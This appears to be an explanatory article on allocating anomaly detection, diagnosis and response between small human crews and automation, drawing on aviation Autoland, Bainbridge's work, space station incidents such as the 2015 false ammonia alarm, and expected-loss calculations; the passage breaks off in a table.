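# Dividing anomaly resolution between human operators and autonomous systems when crews are small

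## Anomalies, human-machine teams and smaller crews

Anomaly resolution means noticing that a machine, vehicle or industrial plant is not behaving as its operators expect, and fixing the problem. People once did nearly all of this work, but automatic systems now do a large share of it, and organisations often take this as a reason to employ fewer operators. How to divide the work between the remaining people and the machines is an old question in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems. It comes up in spacecraft, aircraft, ships, power stations and robotaxis.

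On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop carrying two pilots and no passengers, was climbing through 23,000 feet over Colorado when the cabin rapidly lost pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. The aircraft had Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system that can select an airport, fly there, land and stop without a pilot, and it engaged automatically once the cabin air became too thin. According to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), both pilots were conscious and chose to leave it on. The operating company said they did so because visibility was poor, there were mountains below, ice was forming, they did not know why the cabin had lost pressure, and the emergency system was all-or-nothing. They monitored the system and stood ready to take over. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed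 In-service Activation* notes that a pilot can switch it off at any point.

The landing went well, but an automated voice wrongly announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio. The tower controller, hearing nothing from the crew, treated the King Air as an aircraft without a radio. A flight instructor quoted in CBS News' *Plane makes safe emergency landing in Colorado without a pilot's help* recalled that other flights stayed out of the airspace for about an hour. The account of what the pilots were thinking comes from their employer, and the FAA, the US aviation regulator, opened an investigation. By October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had the system, but Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, still knew of only one real activation. That success shows that the system can work, but it is little evidence of how often it would fail.

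### The basic terms

An anomaly is a reading or event that departs from what operators expect and may signal a fault or a hazard. Resolving it takes five stages: detecting it, diagnosing it, deciding what to do, acting, and verifying that the action worked. Different parties can handle different stages. On the King Air, sensors detected the pressure loss. Nobody diagnosed it in flight, and the only diagnosis sent over the radio was false. The software engaged and the pilots chose not to disengage it, so they shared the decision. The software then flew the plane, and the pilots verified by watching.

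People and autonomous components that share a task in this way form a human-machine team. *Function Allocation in Human-Machine Teaming*, a research review by Begum and Aqlan (2025), defines such a team as at least one person and one machine agent whose work is interdependent and serves a common goal. Function allocation means deciding which tasks the people do and which the machines do.

In supervisory control, a person sets goals, watches and intervenes while a machine runs the task continuously. In manual control, the person does the task directly. The engineer Mary Cummings compared the two at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018). In a small experiment, supervisory control helped under normal conditions. It could slow the response to a simulated accident, though the result was no worse than with manual control.

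Reduced manning means running a system with fewer people than was customary, usually by relying on more automation.

### Why crews shrink, and what the remaining people do

The most obvious reason for smaller crews is to save money. Cummings told the same workshop that businesses see automation as a way to reduce costs, but leave the people who will have to maintain and repair the robots out of their calculations. Another reason is safety, because a vehicle with nobody aboard can go into a minefield or a collapsing tunnel without putting a crew at risk. Where few people are trained to run a machine, an employer also gets more from each by having one person supervise several machines from a single room.

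Engineering habit also favors automation. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, observed that many control engineers regard the human as a disturbance to be designed out of the system. She gave cases where this view has some merit. For example, autonomous haul trucks in mines run day and night in all weather, and they hold their course so exactly that engineers had to program in some variation to stop them from wearing ruts in the road.

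Automating routine anomalies leaves operators with a higher proportion of hard ones. Suppose four people in a control room handle a hundred anomalies a week, ninety of them routine. Each person sees about twenty-five, of which two or three are hard. If automation clears the ninety and management keeps one operator, that operator sees only ten anomalies a week, but all ten are hard, about four times as many hard ones as each person handled before. The operator also has no colleague to ask and no longer gets practice from routine cases. The numbers are invented, but the same selection effect occurs wherever designers automate what they understand best.

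### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) examined how automation affects operators in process plants such as chemical works, with some examples from flight decks. She argued that designers who think people are unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the operator whatever tasks they can't work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and nobody has designed much support for them. In practice, the operator mainly watches the automation and takes over when it fails.

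Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent long enough only monitoring may become an inexperienced one. Such an operator also has trouble interpreting the plant's response, because a strange reading could come from a fault or from a clumsy correction a moment ago. Knowledge also fades without use. People readily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

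Operators also use a shorter-lived kind of knowledge, a mental picture of what the process is doing now and where it is heading. This picture takes time to build, so manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to form it. An operator who must step in at once has little of this knowledge to act on.

Monitoring is harder than it looks. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments going back to 1950 showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Cummings, three decades later, put the limit at 20 to 30 minutes. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the watching, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm has failed. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this problem, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.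 If the computer was installed because it decides faster and on more variables than operators can, they cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable.

The automation hands over control, or the operator steps in, because something is wrong. The process is in an unusual state and needs unusual actions, so the operator should be more skilled and less loaded than average, but is likely to be neither. Automatic control can make matters worse by compensating for a developing fault, which hides the trend until it is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. She also concluded that the most successful automation, where operators rarely have to intervene, may require the most spending on training.

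Her five-page paper reasons from other people's studies, and its claims are not all equally well supported. Experiments support the limit on vigilance, but the loss of skill between generations was a forecast. Official guidance has nonetheless adopted her advice. An FAA design standard requires that users have an active role through meaningful tasks at any level of automation, because passive users may respond more slowly in an emergency and lose skills over time. This requirement is hard to reconcile with a crew so small that each member can only watch.

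### From the Fitts list to levels of automation

Attempts to allocate functions by rule are older than Bainbridge's paper. They started with *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), a report on air traffic control by Henneman, Frick and colleagues, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. Its eleven statements about what humans and machines each do better became known as the Fitts list.

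| People did better | Machines did better |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force with precision |
| Perceiving patterns in light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and adapting procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it fully |
| Keeping large stores of information and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
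| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Judgement | |

Taken literally, the list means a designer should automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to people. Fitts and his colleagues were more careful. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) points out that they said nobody could foresee what machines would one day do, and that they urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over after a breakdown. They gave the example of a pilot who relies on the autopilot and loses the skill of flying by hand. Their report made much of Bainbridge's case thirty-two years earlier, but more people cited it than read it.

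The list still drew heavy criticism, including from Fitts, who in 1962 called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". One complaint is that it has aged. Machine learning is a form of inductive reasoning, and by 2011 de Winter and Dodou could already name face recognition among the tasks at which computers beat people in some conditions. Another complaint is that the list treats a person and a machine as interchangeable parts. Sidney Dekker and David Woods, two researchers on safety and automation, objected that handing a task to a computer changes the work, and with it what people are good and bad at, rather than simply removing a human weakness. Bainbridge made the related point that the list leaves out how people and machines will work together and how the operator will keep any skill.

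De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a theory because it is simple and general and predicts fairly well which tasks engineers have automated. That may be right, but on their reading the list explains allocation decisions after they are made and was never meant to guide them, even though a designer with a new system and a small crew needs that guidance.

The next step was to treat automation as a matter of degree. A ten-level scale from the 1970s, which Cummings reproduces, runs from a computer that gives no help to one that acts alone and ignores the human. At the lower levels the computer offers options, narrows them down, or suggests one. At level five it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level six it gives the person a limited time to veto the action. At level seven it acts and then informs the person, and above that it informs them only if asked or if it decides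 to.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, then applied the scale separately to four stages of a task, which are acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A system can be highly automated at one stage and barely at another. These stages closely match the first four of anomaly resolution, and verifying amounts to returning to the first. Autoland engaged at roughly level seven, because it acted and then announced what it was doing, though the crew could still stop it. Their premise is that automation changes human activity and does not just replace it, so they also consider how each setting affects people's workload (the share of their time and mental capacity in use), awareness of the situation, tendency to overtrust the machine, and skills.

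Designers can also misuse this scheme. Cummings complained at the 2018 workshop that literal-minded students who are told a level five exists set out to build a level-five system, even though a single mission needs several levels for different tasks and phases.

Any fixed setting also has the problem that the right division of labour depends on the situation, including how much time there is to respond. Bainbridge held that if a plant can safely keep running for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. If the failure develops within seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, and engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. When a failure develops at a speed between these two, operators can gain time by using responses they have practised in a simulator.

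The best division of work also depends on workload. Bainbridge described experiments in which people controlled a single process better by hand, while in a busy cockpit simulator an autopilot improved the overall result. In another experiment, the computer took over decisions only when tasks began to queue, after one waiting task if the person was flying manually and after three if the autopilot was on. One observer found that people were content to let the computer assign the work when they had little to do but were much more likely to override it when they were busy, the reverse of what a designer would hope for.

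The division of work also depends on how the tasks depend on each other. When an Airbus A320 lost thrust over New York in 2009, the captain chose to ditch in the Hudson River. Cummings recounts that the flight-control system trimmed the aircraft, computed the best glide speed and adjusted the pitch, which pilots find difficult to hold. The Fitts list correctly assigns judgement to the human and computation to the machine, but it doesn't account for the fact that each contribution was useful only because of the other.

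Recent research has turned to dynamic allocation, in which tasks move between person and machine as conditions change. Begum and Aqlan describe schemes that reassign work according to the operator's workload, the operator's trust in the machine, or the estimated risk. The tests they report took place in simulation, and de Winter and Dodou had already complained that many earlier models had never been used outside the laboratory. After twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, Jamieson and Skraaning report that human factors models have been of little use in predicting how well people and automation perform. The stages and levels of automation are still useful for describing a design, but to choose a design, a designer has to know which anomalies the system will produce, how fast each develops, and what else the operator will be doing when it occurs.

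## Listing the anomalies and what each demands

A designer can make a table with one row for each anomaly the system might produce. Each row records how long people have before harm occurs, how severe the harm would be, whether people can undo the response, whether anyone foresaw the cause, what evidence is missing, and who or what could obtain it. The designer considers probability later, when comparing the expected losses from giving a job to a person with those from giving it to a machine.

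### What goes in the table

Time until harm comes first because it limits every other choice. On the International Space Station, a crew losing cabin air works out the "reserve time" left before the pressure falls to 490 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), when some key equipment stops working. Tobias and McMillan (2023), in *Evolution of Hardware and Philosophy of Emergency Response Actions*, give a formula equivalent to

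T = (P / r) × ln(P / Pmin)

where P is the current pressure, r is the rate at which it is falling, and Pmin is the 490 mmHg limit. At 760 mmHg, with the pressure falling by 1 mmHg a minute, the crew has about 334 minutes. Dividing the 270 mmHg to spare by the leak rate gives only 270 minutes, because it ignores the fact that a leak slows as the pressure drops. If the crew closes a hatch and leaves the leak drawing on half the volume, the pressure on that side falls twice as fast and the time halves. Crews learn to do this sum with a hand-held gauge, a watch and printed charts, in case the computers are down. When ten minutes remain, they stop looking for the leak and retreat.

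The time available depends on the vehicle as well as the fault. A leak that would take six and a half hours to lower the station's pressure to the evacuation level would take less than ten minutes on Orion, NASA's Moon capsule, which has about 2 percent of the station's volume. A designer therefore can't copy rows from one vehicle's table into another's.

The harder a response is to undo, the more evidence it needs. A crew can restart a fan that software stopped by mistake, so designers can let software stop fans on weak evidence. Closing a hatch during an air leak is riskier, because the pressure difference may hold the hatch shut.

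Engineers can write a procedure or a program for a cause they have foreseen. *Capability Considerations for Enhancing Safety on Long Duration Crewed Missions* (Wu and Vera) reports that the station's alarm system covers about 80 types of emergency and 800 types of warning, all of which engineers anticipated. But written responses are only "one failure deep" (Vera, 2025, *From Space to Street*), so a second failure on top of the first can leave the crew without a procedure.

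For the last two entries, the crew may have to gather evidence themselves. Most toxic spills on the station trigger no sensor, so a crew member has to notice them and raise the alarm by hand. Smoke detectors give the alarm for a fire behind a panel, but someone may still have to push a gas analyser's probe through a small port to find the source.

Designers can fill in much of the table by interviewing people who do the work. Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, interviewed 27 experts on uncrewed vehicles in four groups, using what they learned from each group to prepare for the next. Six experts first corrected a list of roles and tasks. Thirteen experts from a drone company then judged how people and automation shared each task and how they should share it in future. The researchers asked what automation could be expected to do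 and avoided asking which displays the experts liked, because their earlier work had found that intuitions about displays were unreliable.

Interviews of this kind record the anomalies people expect, so they miss any that nobody has imagined. The table therefore also needs a row for an anomaly of unknown cause, with cautious entries for time and severity.

### What NASA learned from past anomalies

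A trip to Mars would be an extreme case of reduced manning. When Mars is farthest from Earth, radio signals take about 22 minutes each way, so a crew there would wait at least 44 minutes for an answer. *Extreme Problem Solving*, by McTigue, Parisi and colleagues, estimates that about four astronauts would have to do what more than 80 experts on the ground do now. Those experts cover 22 specialties and have over 600 years of combined console experience. They also use data that is often unavailable on board. Current training teaches crews to follow the ground's instructions exactly.

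To find out what the experts do, Panontin, Parisi and colleagues (2021) analysed records of malfunctions on the station and the Apollo missions. They observed NASA's anomaly teams remotely, interviewed astronauts, flight controllers and instructors, and studied how people troubleshoot in similar fields. From this work, McTigue and colleagues concluded that crews will need better access to engineering data, training they can call up when a problem occurs, and help forming and testing explanations. They will also need to understand how an action in one system affects others, and how soon.

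The records show roughly how often such problems occur. The 11 crewed Apollo missions had 362 anomalies. Vera counts 35 of them as significant, or about three per mission. For the station, Vera counts 33 vehicle incidents that required urgent diagnosis, an average of 1.7 a year. Class 2 alarms, which call for immediate action to prevent injury or damage, averaged 29 a year.

McTigue and colleagues had earlier counted only 18 urgent vehicle incidents. The total number of high-priority anomalies rose only from 67 to 68 between the two counts, so most of the increase in urgent incidents probably comes from reclassifying old ones. The rate therefore depends heavily on how analysts define "urgent".

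At 1.7 urgent incidents a year, a three-year Mars mission would have about five. A new vehicle might have more, since over 65 percent of the station's high-priority anomalies occurred between 2000 and 2006. In *Supporting Crew Autonomy in Deep Space Exploration*, Wu and Vera (2019) estimate a more than 60 percent chance of at least one such anomaly in any 30-day period of the first years. If the anomalies had occurred at random and at a steady rate through 2006, the chance would be nearer 40 to 45 percent, so their estimate may reflect a period when anomalies were more frequent. The estimate applies to Mars only if the new ship fails about as often as the station, which is much larger and was assembled in orbit by crews.

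### Why to allocate each stage separately

Once someone notices an anomaly, troubleshooting and contingency management begin. Troubleshooting means thinking of possible causes, testing each against the observations, and finding evidence that distinguishes between those that remain. Contingency management means deciding what to do in the meantime. It includes safing, an action approved in advance that puts the system into a safe state before anyone knows the cause. Wu and Vera note that the two jobs usually run in parallel and that each affects the other.

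Safing has to be fast, but a wrong diagnosis is acceptable if the response does little damage and people can reverse it. Troubleshooting needs evidence and wide knowledge, and may take days. If people handle a fast anomaly alone, it may do harm before they understand it, while software handling it alone would have to diagnose causes its programmers never considered. Dividing the work by stage avoids both problems, because software can isolate the hazard at once and give people time to diagnose it.

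On 11 December 2013, for example, software on the station switched off a pump because the ammonia in one of the two external cooling loops had become too cold. The station lost half its external cooling capacity. Flight controllers shifted heat to the other loop, powered down equipment and tried to restart the pump while tracing the fault to a valve that did not respond properly to commands. The repair took 14 days and two spacewalks.

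Parisi, McTigue and colleagues (2022), in *Extreme Problem Solving II*, worked out what the same failure would require of a crew on the way to Mars. In the first half hour, the crew would have to make sense of more than 30 alarms from several systems, then diagnose the valve themselves, because controllers on Earth would not send commands based on old data. If they trusted the command to bypass cooling and missed that the valve had jammed open, they might think the loop was safe while it circulated fluid cold enough to freeze a heat exchanger and cause an ammonia leak. They would also have to choose between leaving the pump off, which would let equipment overheat, and running it, which would risk freezing the heat exchanger.

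The crew would therefore need different help at each stage, such as alarm-grouping software for detection and engineering descriptions of the loop for diagnosis. The researchers did this exercise on paper and called their timeline optimistic, so the exercise shows which decisions a crew would face but not how well they would make them.

The case also shows why the severity entry should include the next failure. Throughout the two weeks, one more failure would have left the station with no cooling. Vera lists "next-worst outcome" among the factors that guide flight controllers' decisions, along with how soon an effect will arrive, whether several symptoms have a common cause, and which other readings would confirm the problem.

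### The ammonia alarm of 14 January 2015

Water loops carry heat away from equipment inside the station. In the US-led part, heat exchangers transfer this heat to ammonia loops, which engineers keep outside the cabin because ammonia is toxic. The ammonia loops run at about ten times the pressure of the water loops, so if a heat exchanger breaks, ammonia can flood the water loop, burst its weakest component and reach the cabin air.

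In *Impacts of an Ammonia Leak on the Cabin Atmosphere*, Duchesne, Sweterlitsch and colleagues modelled a hole 1.27 millimetres wide, about the smallest they class as a rupture. Ammonia reached the cabin after 10.75 minutes. With air still circulating between the segments, the concentration in the US segment rose to about 41,000 parts per million over the next 15 minutes. A level of 300 is immediately dangerous, and 5,000 is rapidly fatal. A larger hole would leave less time. The station cannot adequately clean that much ammonia from the air, so even if the crew escaped, they would lose access to the US segment. Tobias and McMillan call this the least likely of the emergencies NASA prepares for, but potentially the most severe.

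Early on 14 January 2015, a toxic-atmosphere alarm went off. NASA's accounts give times from 2:49 to 3:58 a.m. in Houston. Harding (2015), in *ISS returning to normal following false ammonia leak alert*, gives the readings behind the alarm. The fluid level in a water loop's accumulator, a tank that absorbs changes in volume, appeared to jump by 15 percentage points to 55 percent, and the loop pressure rose slightly. Two seconds after the alarm, three cards failed in the relay computer that supplied these readings, so controllers could no longer see the accumulator level.

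Software immediately stopped the fans and closed the vents between modules, according to NASA's *New Book Offers Inside Look at Station Flight Controllers*. The crew put on masks, moved to the Russian segment, which has no ammonia systems, and closed the hatch. They found no ammonia in the air there. One of the two external cooling loops also shut down. NASA's *Station Managers Allow Crew Back In U.S. Segment* attributes the shutdown to the station's protection software, while Harding attributes it to controllers on the ground.

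Controllers looked for the other signs they expected from a leak and did not find them. They briefly let the crew back into the US segment, where the crew's measurements again showed no ammonia. Then the cabin pressure rose, as it would in a real leak, and the crew retreated again. By 6 a.m., Mission Control had told the crew that sensor problems, partial computer failures and thermal effects might have combined to produce false signs of a leak (collectSPACE, 2015).

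To settle the question, controllers restarted the water loop and switched the relay computer off and on, and the accumulator reading came back normal. They concluded that the first reading had been false and that the rise in cabin pressure, which had seemed to confirm it independently, was a side effect of the response. The ventilation had stopped and equipment had powered down, and the crew's masks release oxygen into the cabin. At 2:06 p.m., according to NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2015), the crew went back in wearing masks, tested the air and found no ammonia. The Moscow Times' *ISS Astronauts Leave Russian Segment After Ammonia Warning Proven False* (2015) puts this about 11 hours after the alarm; NASA's book gives nine.

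Half the power loads in three modules were still off the day after safing, according to NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2015). Restarting the ammonia loop after the false alarm also risked causing a real leak. *The January 2015 Repressurization of ISS ATCS Loop B*, by Ungar, Rankin and colleagues, describes an 18-litre bubble of vapour in the loop and ammonia as cold as −30°C in the tank that would refill it. The cold ammonia could have frozen a heat exchanger, which is one way a leak can start.

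The table below gives the entries for this alarm, with the 2013 cooling failure and a cabin air leak for comparison.

| Entry | Ammonia alarm, 2015 | Cooling pump shutdown, 2013 | Cabin air leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until harm | About 11 minutes for a small rupture, less for a larger one | Pump recovery had to begin within the first hour | Minutes to hours, recalculated as the leak rate changes |
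| Severity | Death; loss of the US segment | Half of external cooling lost; all of it after one more failure | Death; loss of a module or the station |
| Can people undo the response? | Fans and hatch, quickly; cooling loop, slowly and with some risk | Equipment shutdowns, yes; running the pump risked freezing | Possibly not, if pressure holds a hatch shut |
| Foreseen cause? | The leak, yes; the data fault that imitated it, apparently not | Overcooling, yes; the valve fault needed investigation | Yes, but not the location |
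| Missing evidence | Ammonia level in the US segment; true accumulator level | Actual state of the valve | Which module is leaking |
| Who could obtain it? | Crew, by going back in; controllers, by resetting the relay computer | Controllers and engineers on the ground | Crew, by closing off one volume at a time |

Filling in the last two rows before the flight could have exposed a weakness. Harding reports that with the crew out of the US segment, only a monitor in the Japanese laboratory could measure ammonia there, and nobody had plugged it in. The crew couldn't reach it after closing the hatch. A designer who asks who can obtain the evidence after safing as well as before would have a reason to keep that monitor running.

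The entries also show how to divide the stages among software, crew and ground. Software detected the apparent leak and began isolating it, and the crew followed a memorised response. People on the ground did most of the diagnosis, and the crew verified the result by measuring the air. When a Mars mission is farthest from Earth, a reply from the ground could not arrive until 44 minutes after the alarm. That is too late for isolation, but a diagnosis that took most of a day could still use help from Earth, provided the crew had somewhere safe to wait. Orion has no separate compartment to retreat to, so this division would not work there.

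### AI that gathers evidence without control of the vehicle

Existing diagnostic software mostly helps with causes that someone has anticipated. NASA's Advanced Caution and Warning System suggests likely sources of a failure and suitable procedures. Wu and Vera report that flight controllers who tested it noticed less workload and the crew noticed better situational awareness. But the system can only help with problems covered by the knowledge its engineers coded into it. IBM and NASA also built an adviser for pilots that searched manuals and incident reports. In a test based on one real incident, it ranked the correct answers first. But the experts who helped train it had trouble thinking of questions they didn't normally ask, which is a serious problem for a tool meant for rare events.

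AI agents based on large language models can search more widely and choose their own next steps, but they have seldom had the authority to fix what they find. Vatankhah Barenji and Khoshgoftar (2025), in *Agentic AI for Autonomous Anomaly Management in Complex Systems*, reviewed 89 articles on such agents and more than 52 on anomaly management. They found that most applications stopped at detecting and interpreting anomalies, while human experts chose and timed the intervention. They argue for moving to fully autonomous systems, which could be faster and more consistent. Their review is stronger evidence for the description of current practice than for this forecast, because it includes no trial of an agent handling anomalies from start to finish.

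In *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage*, Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher (2026) propose separating "epistemic actions", which gather information, from "operational actions", which change the vehicle or commit the crew to a serious response. An AI agent could propose questions for the crew, request data or send a robot to inspect something, but only from a fixed list and after a permission check. Conventional software would carry out operational actions, which would need the crew's approval unless they were safing actions that people had approved in advance. With no crew aboard, the system could carry out only reversible actions authorised in advance.

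The agent also doesn't decide how likely each explanation is. Other software keeps the official record, storing every piece of evidence with its source, time, place and quality. It distinguishes between a measurement that found no ammonia, one that failed and one that nobody took. In 2015, measurements found no ammonia in the Russian segment, but controllers had no ammonia readings from the US segment for most of the day.

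The researchers apply the design to a version of the 2015 alarm that occurs on the way to Mars. Software isolates the ventilation, and the agent asks the crew whether they noticed irritation, haze or odd noises before they left. A free-flying robot already in the closed module then looks for damage and measures ammonia near the heat exchanger. A negative result makes an instrument fault more likely, but it covers only one place, so the crew stays isolated. They authorise a reset of the relay computer and return only after a separate measurement of the cabin air.

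Lopez-Francos and colleagues built a prototype with a small desktop robot to talk to the crew and a wheeled robot standing in for the free-flyer. The wheeled robot drove to a mock equipment rack and took real pictures, but the spacecraft data and the ammonia reading were simulated. In the run they describe, the whole sequence worked from alarm to recovery, which shows that the parts can work together. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure whether the system improved diagnosis or human performance. They also built the scenario around an alarm already known to be false. A real leak would be a harder test, as would missing, delayed or conflicting evidence, which they leave for future work.

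In practice, the two kinds of action also overlap. In 2015, some of the most useful evidence came from restarting a water loop and resetting a computer, both of which changed the vehicle. The proposed rules would require the crew to approve such steps. This is sensible, but it means that an agent limited to gathering information could not finish the diagnosis alone.

Better equipment can sometimes turn a risky test into a safe one. To find an air leak, station crews used to close a hatch briefly and feel which way the pressure pushed it, at some risk of being unable to open it again. NASA has since given them a flimsy panel to cover the hatchway. The panel bows towards the leak or comes off its seals, showing the crew which side is losing air, and it collapses if they need to get through.

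## Choosing between the human and the automation

Once the table is complete, a designer can estimate how much harm each party's mistakes would do and give the job to the one whose mistakes would do less. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a simple formula for making this comparison in failure detection, which means deciding whether an event is a real fault or harmless. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to get the numbers and to deal with jobs that people and machines share.

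### The expected-value rule

A detector, whether a person or a program, can miss a real fault by treating it as harmless, or raise a false alarm by treating a harmless event as a fault. Its miss rate is the share of real faults that it misses, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that it treats as faults.

Let p be the chance that an event is a real fault. The chance of a miss is then p × miss rate, because there has to be a fault and the detector has to miss it. The chance of a false alarm is (1 − p) × false-alarm rate. Multiplying each chance by the cost of the mistake and adding the results gives the average loss per event:

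expected loss = p × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

The designer calculates this loss for the human and for the automation, and gives the task to whichever has the lower loss. Both calculations use the same p and the same two costs because these don't depend on who does the task.

Correct decisions can have costs and benefits too. The designer can include them by setting the cost of each error to the cost of handling the event wrongly minus the cost of handling it correctly. If a leak costs 50 when the crew catches it and 1,050 when they miss it, the cost of a miss is 1,000.

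A party that makes fewer mistakes of both kinds should do the job whatever the probability and the costs. If one party has fewer misses and the other has fewer false alarms, the choice depends on p. The two losses are equal when

p / (1 − p) = (difference in false-alarm rates × cost of a false alarm) / (difference in miss rates × cost of a miss)

Below this switching point, almost every event is harmless, so the better choice is whichever of the human and the automation raises fewer false alarms. Above it, the better choice is whichever misses fewer anomalies.

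### A worked example

Suppose that 2 percent of events are real faults, and that a miss carries a penalty of 1,000 and a false alarm a penalty of 10. The human misses 20 percent of faults and raises a false alarm on 2 percent of harmless events. The automation misses 5 percent of faults but raises a false alarm on 15 percent of harmless events. All these numbers are invented. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 events, of which 200 are faults.

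| Who decides | Faults missed | False alarms | Expected loss per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 40 | 196 | 4.2 |
| Automation | 10 | 1,470 | 2.5 |
| Human who reaches 70% of events in time | 88 | 137 | 8.9 |
| Nobody: treat every event as a fault | 0 | 9,800 | 9.8 |
| Nobody: treat every event as harmless | 200 | 0 | 20.0 |

The automation is the better choice despite its 1,274 extra false alarms, because it catches 30 more faults and each is worth 100 false alarms. If engineers made the equipment reliable enough to push p below about 0.86 percent, the human would become the better choice, even with no change in the accuracy of either.

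The third row applies to an operator who is busy elsewhere and reaches only 70 percent of events before the deadline. The actual share would depend on how many machines the operator supervises and how long each problem takes. A fault that the operator doesn't reach counts as a miss, so the operator now catches 80 percent of 70 percent of faults, or 56 percent. The loss more than doubles to 8.9, and the switching point falls to about 0.35 percent. Cutting a crew can therefore change whether an operator or the automation should do a job, even if the people who remain are as skilled as before.

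The last two rows are worth calculating for any real system because they need no detector. In this example, the overstretched operator does only slightly better than treating every event as a fault.

### How wrong the inputs can be

A program's miss rate for serious faults is hard to measure because such faults are rare. Even if a program had caught all 33 of the space station's urgent incidents, its true miss rate could still be nearly 9 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

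But the designer may not need an exact figure. In the example, the automation remains the better choice as long as it misses fewer than about 13.6 percent of faults. If it caught 21 test faults in a row, the designer could be 95 percent confident that it met this standard, provided the test faults resembled real ones. It is therefore sensible to work out how wrong each input would have to be to change the answer, and then ask whether an error of that size is plausible.

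A single miss rate for the human is also a simplification. MITRE's *Lessons Lost*, a review of research on failure detection, describes 1976 work on operators who lacked good information. Workload stress impaired their thinking more when a failure developed continuously than when it was abrupt, and more when a signal's frequency or variability fell than when it rose. An average could be wrong for every one of these cases, so the designer should do the calculation separately for each row of the table.

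People also disagree about costs. If a false alarm in the example cost more than about 24 instead of 10, the human would become the better choice. The 2015 ammonia alarm shows why such a figure is hard to settle. A designer who counted only the lost working time would put the cost far lower than one who also counted the risk of causing a real leak during the restart.

Estimates of p are worse still when they come from intuition. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) summarises research showing that people estimate proportions fairly well unless the true value is close to 0 or 1. They tend to treat one in 100,000 and one in 100 million as much the same. Few engineers could tell by intuition whether a fault rate was 0.35 or 0.86 percent, and in the example the choice may depend on that difference.

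Sheridan and Nadler also note that people often neglect base rates, meaning how common something is. This can make an alarm that catches 95 percent of faults seem more trustworthy than it is. In the example, the automation raises 1,660 alarms per 10,000 events, and only 190 of them, about one in nine, are real.

Faults that nobody has imagined have no base rate, and automation may be unable to recognise them. Suppose the automation misses 5 percent of foreseen faults and every unforeseen one. If more than about 9 percent of faults are unforeseen, the human becomes the better choice. This assumes the human still catches 80 percent of unforeseen faults, which is probably generous. Even so, a fairly small share of unforeseen faults can outweigh a large advantage on familiar ones, and designers who test automation only on faults they have thought of will not discover this.

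Some events, such as a pump bearing wearing halfway through, are neither clearly faults nor clearly harmless. *Fuzzy signal detection theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) extends the standard theory to signals that are present to some degree. A designer who uses the simpler rule has to decide where a fault begins, and moving that threshold changes p and both error rates.

### An alarm with a person behind it

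The rule assumes that either the human or the automation does the whole job. When both watch for faults, the result depends on how the designer combines their judgements.

If either party can trigger the response and their mistakes are independent, both miss the same fault only 1 percent of the time (5 percent of 20 percent). The expected loss falls to about 1.8, which is lower than for either party alone. If the automation's alarm triggers a response only when the person agrees, false alarms almost disappear, but a fault gets through if either party misses it. The expected loss then rises to about 4.8, higher than for either party alone. Adding this human check to the automation would reduce the expected loss only if the loss from a false alarm were more than about 26.

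Having a person monitor alongside the automation improves fault detection only if the person catches some faults that the automation misses. When both rely on the same sensor, the person may miss every fault that the automation misses. Correlated evidence can also make a false alarm seem real. For example, the response to the 2015 ammonia alarm raised the cabin pressure, which seemed to confirm the leak.

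Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed alarms of this kind mathematically, with flight decks, automated factories and power-station control rooms in mind. In their model, the alarm and the person receive noisy, partly correlated signals, and the person may investigate when the alarm sounds. They showed that the threshold designers usually choose, which best balances misses and false alarms for the alarm alone, is not the best one for the alarm and the person together. They concluded that designers could improve the whole system considerably by choosing the threshold to suit the operator's workload.

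Extending the example shows why. Suppose the automation has two settings. The sensitive one has the error rates already given, and the strict one misses 18 percent of faults and raises false alarms on 4 percent of harmless events. The table gives the expected loss per event for each setting.

| Alarm setting | Alarm acts alone | Person checks every alarm | Person has time for 60 alarms per 1,000 events |
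|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 2.5 | 4.8 | 14.5 |
| Strict | 4.0 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

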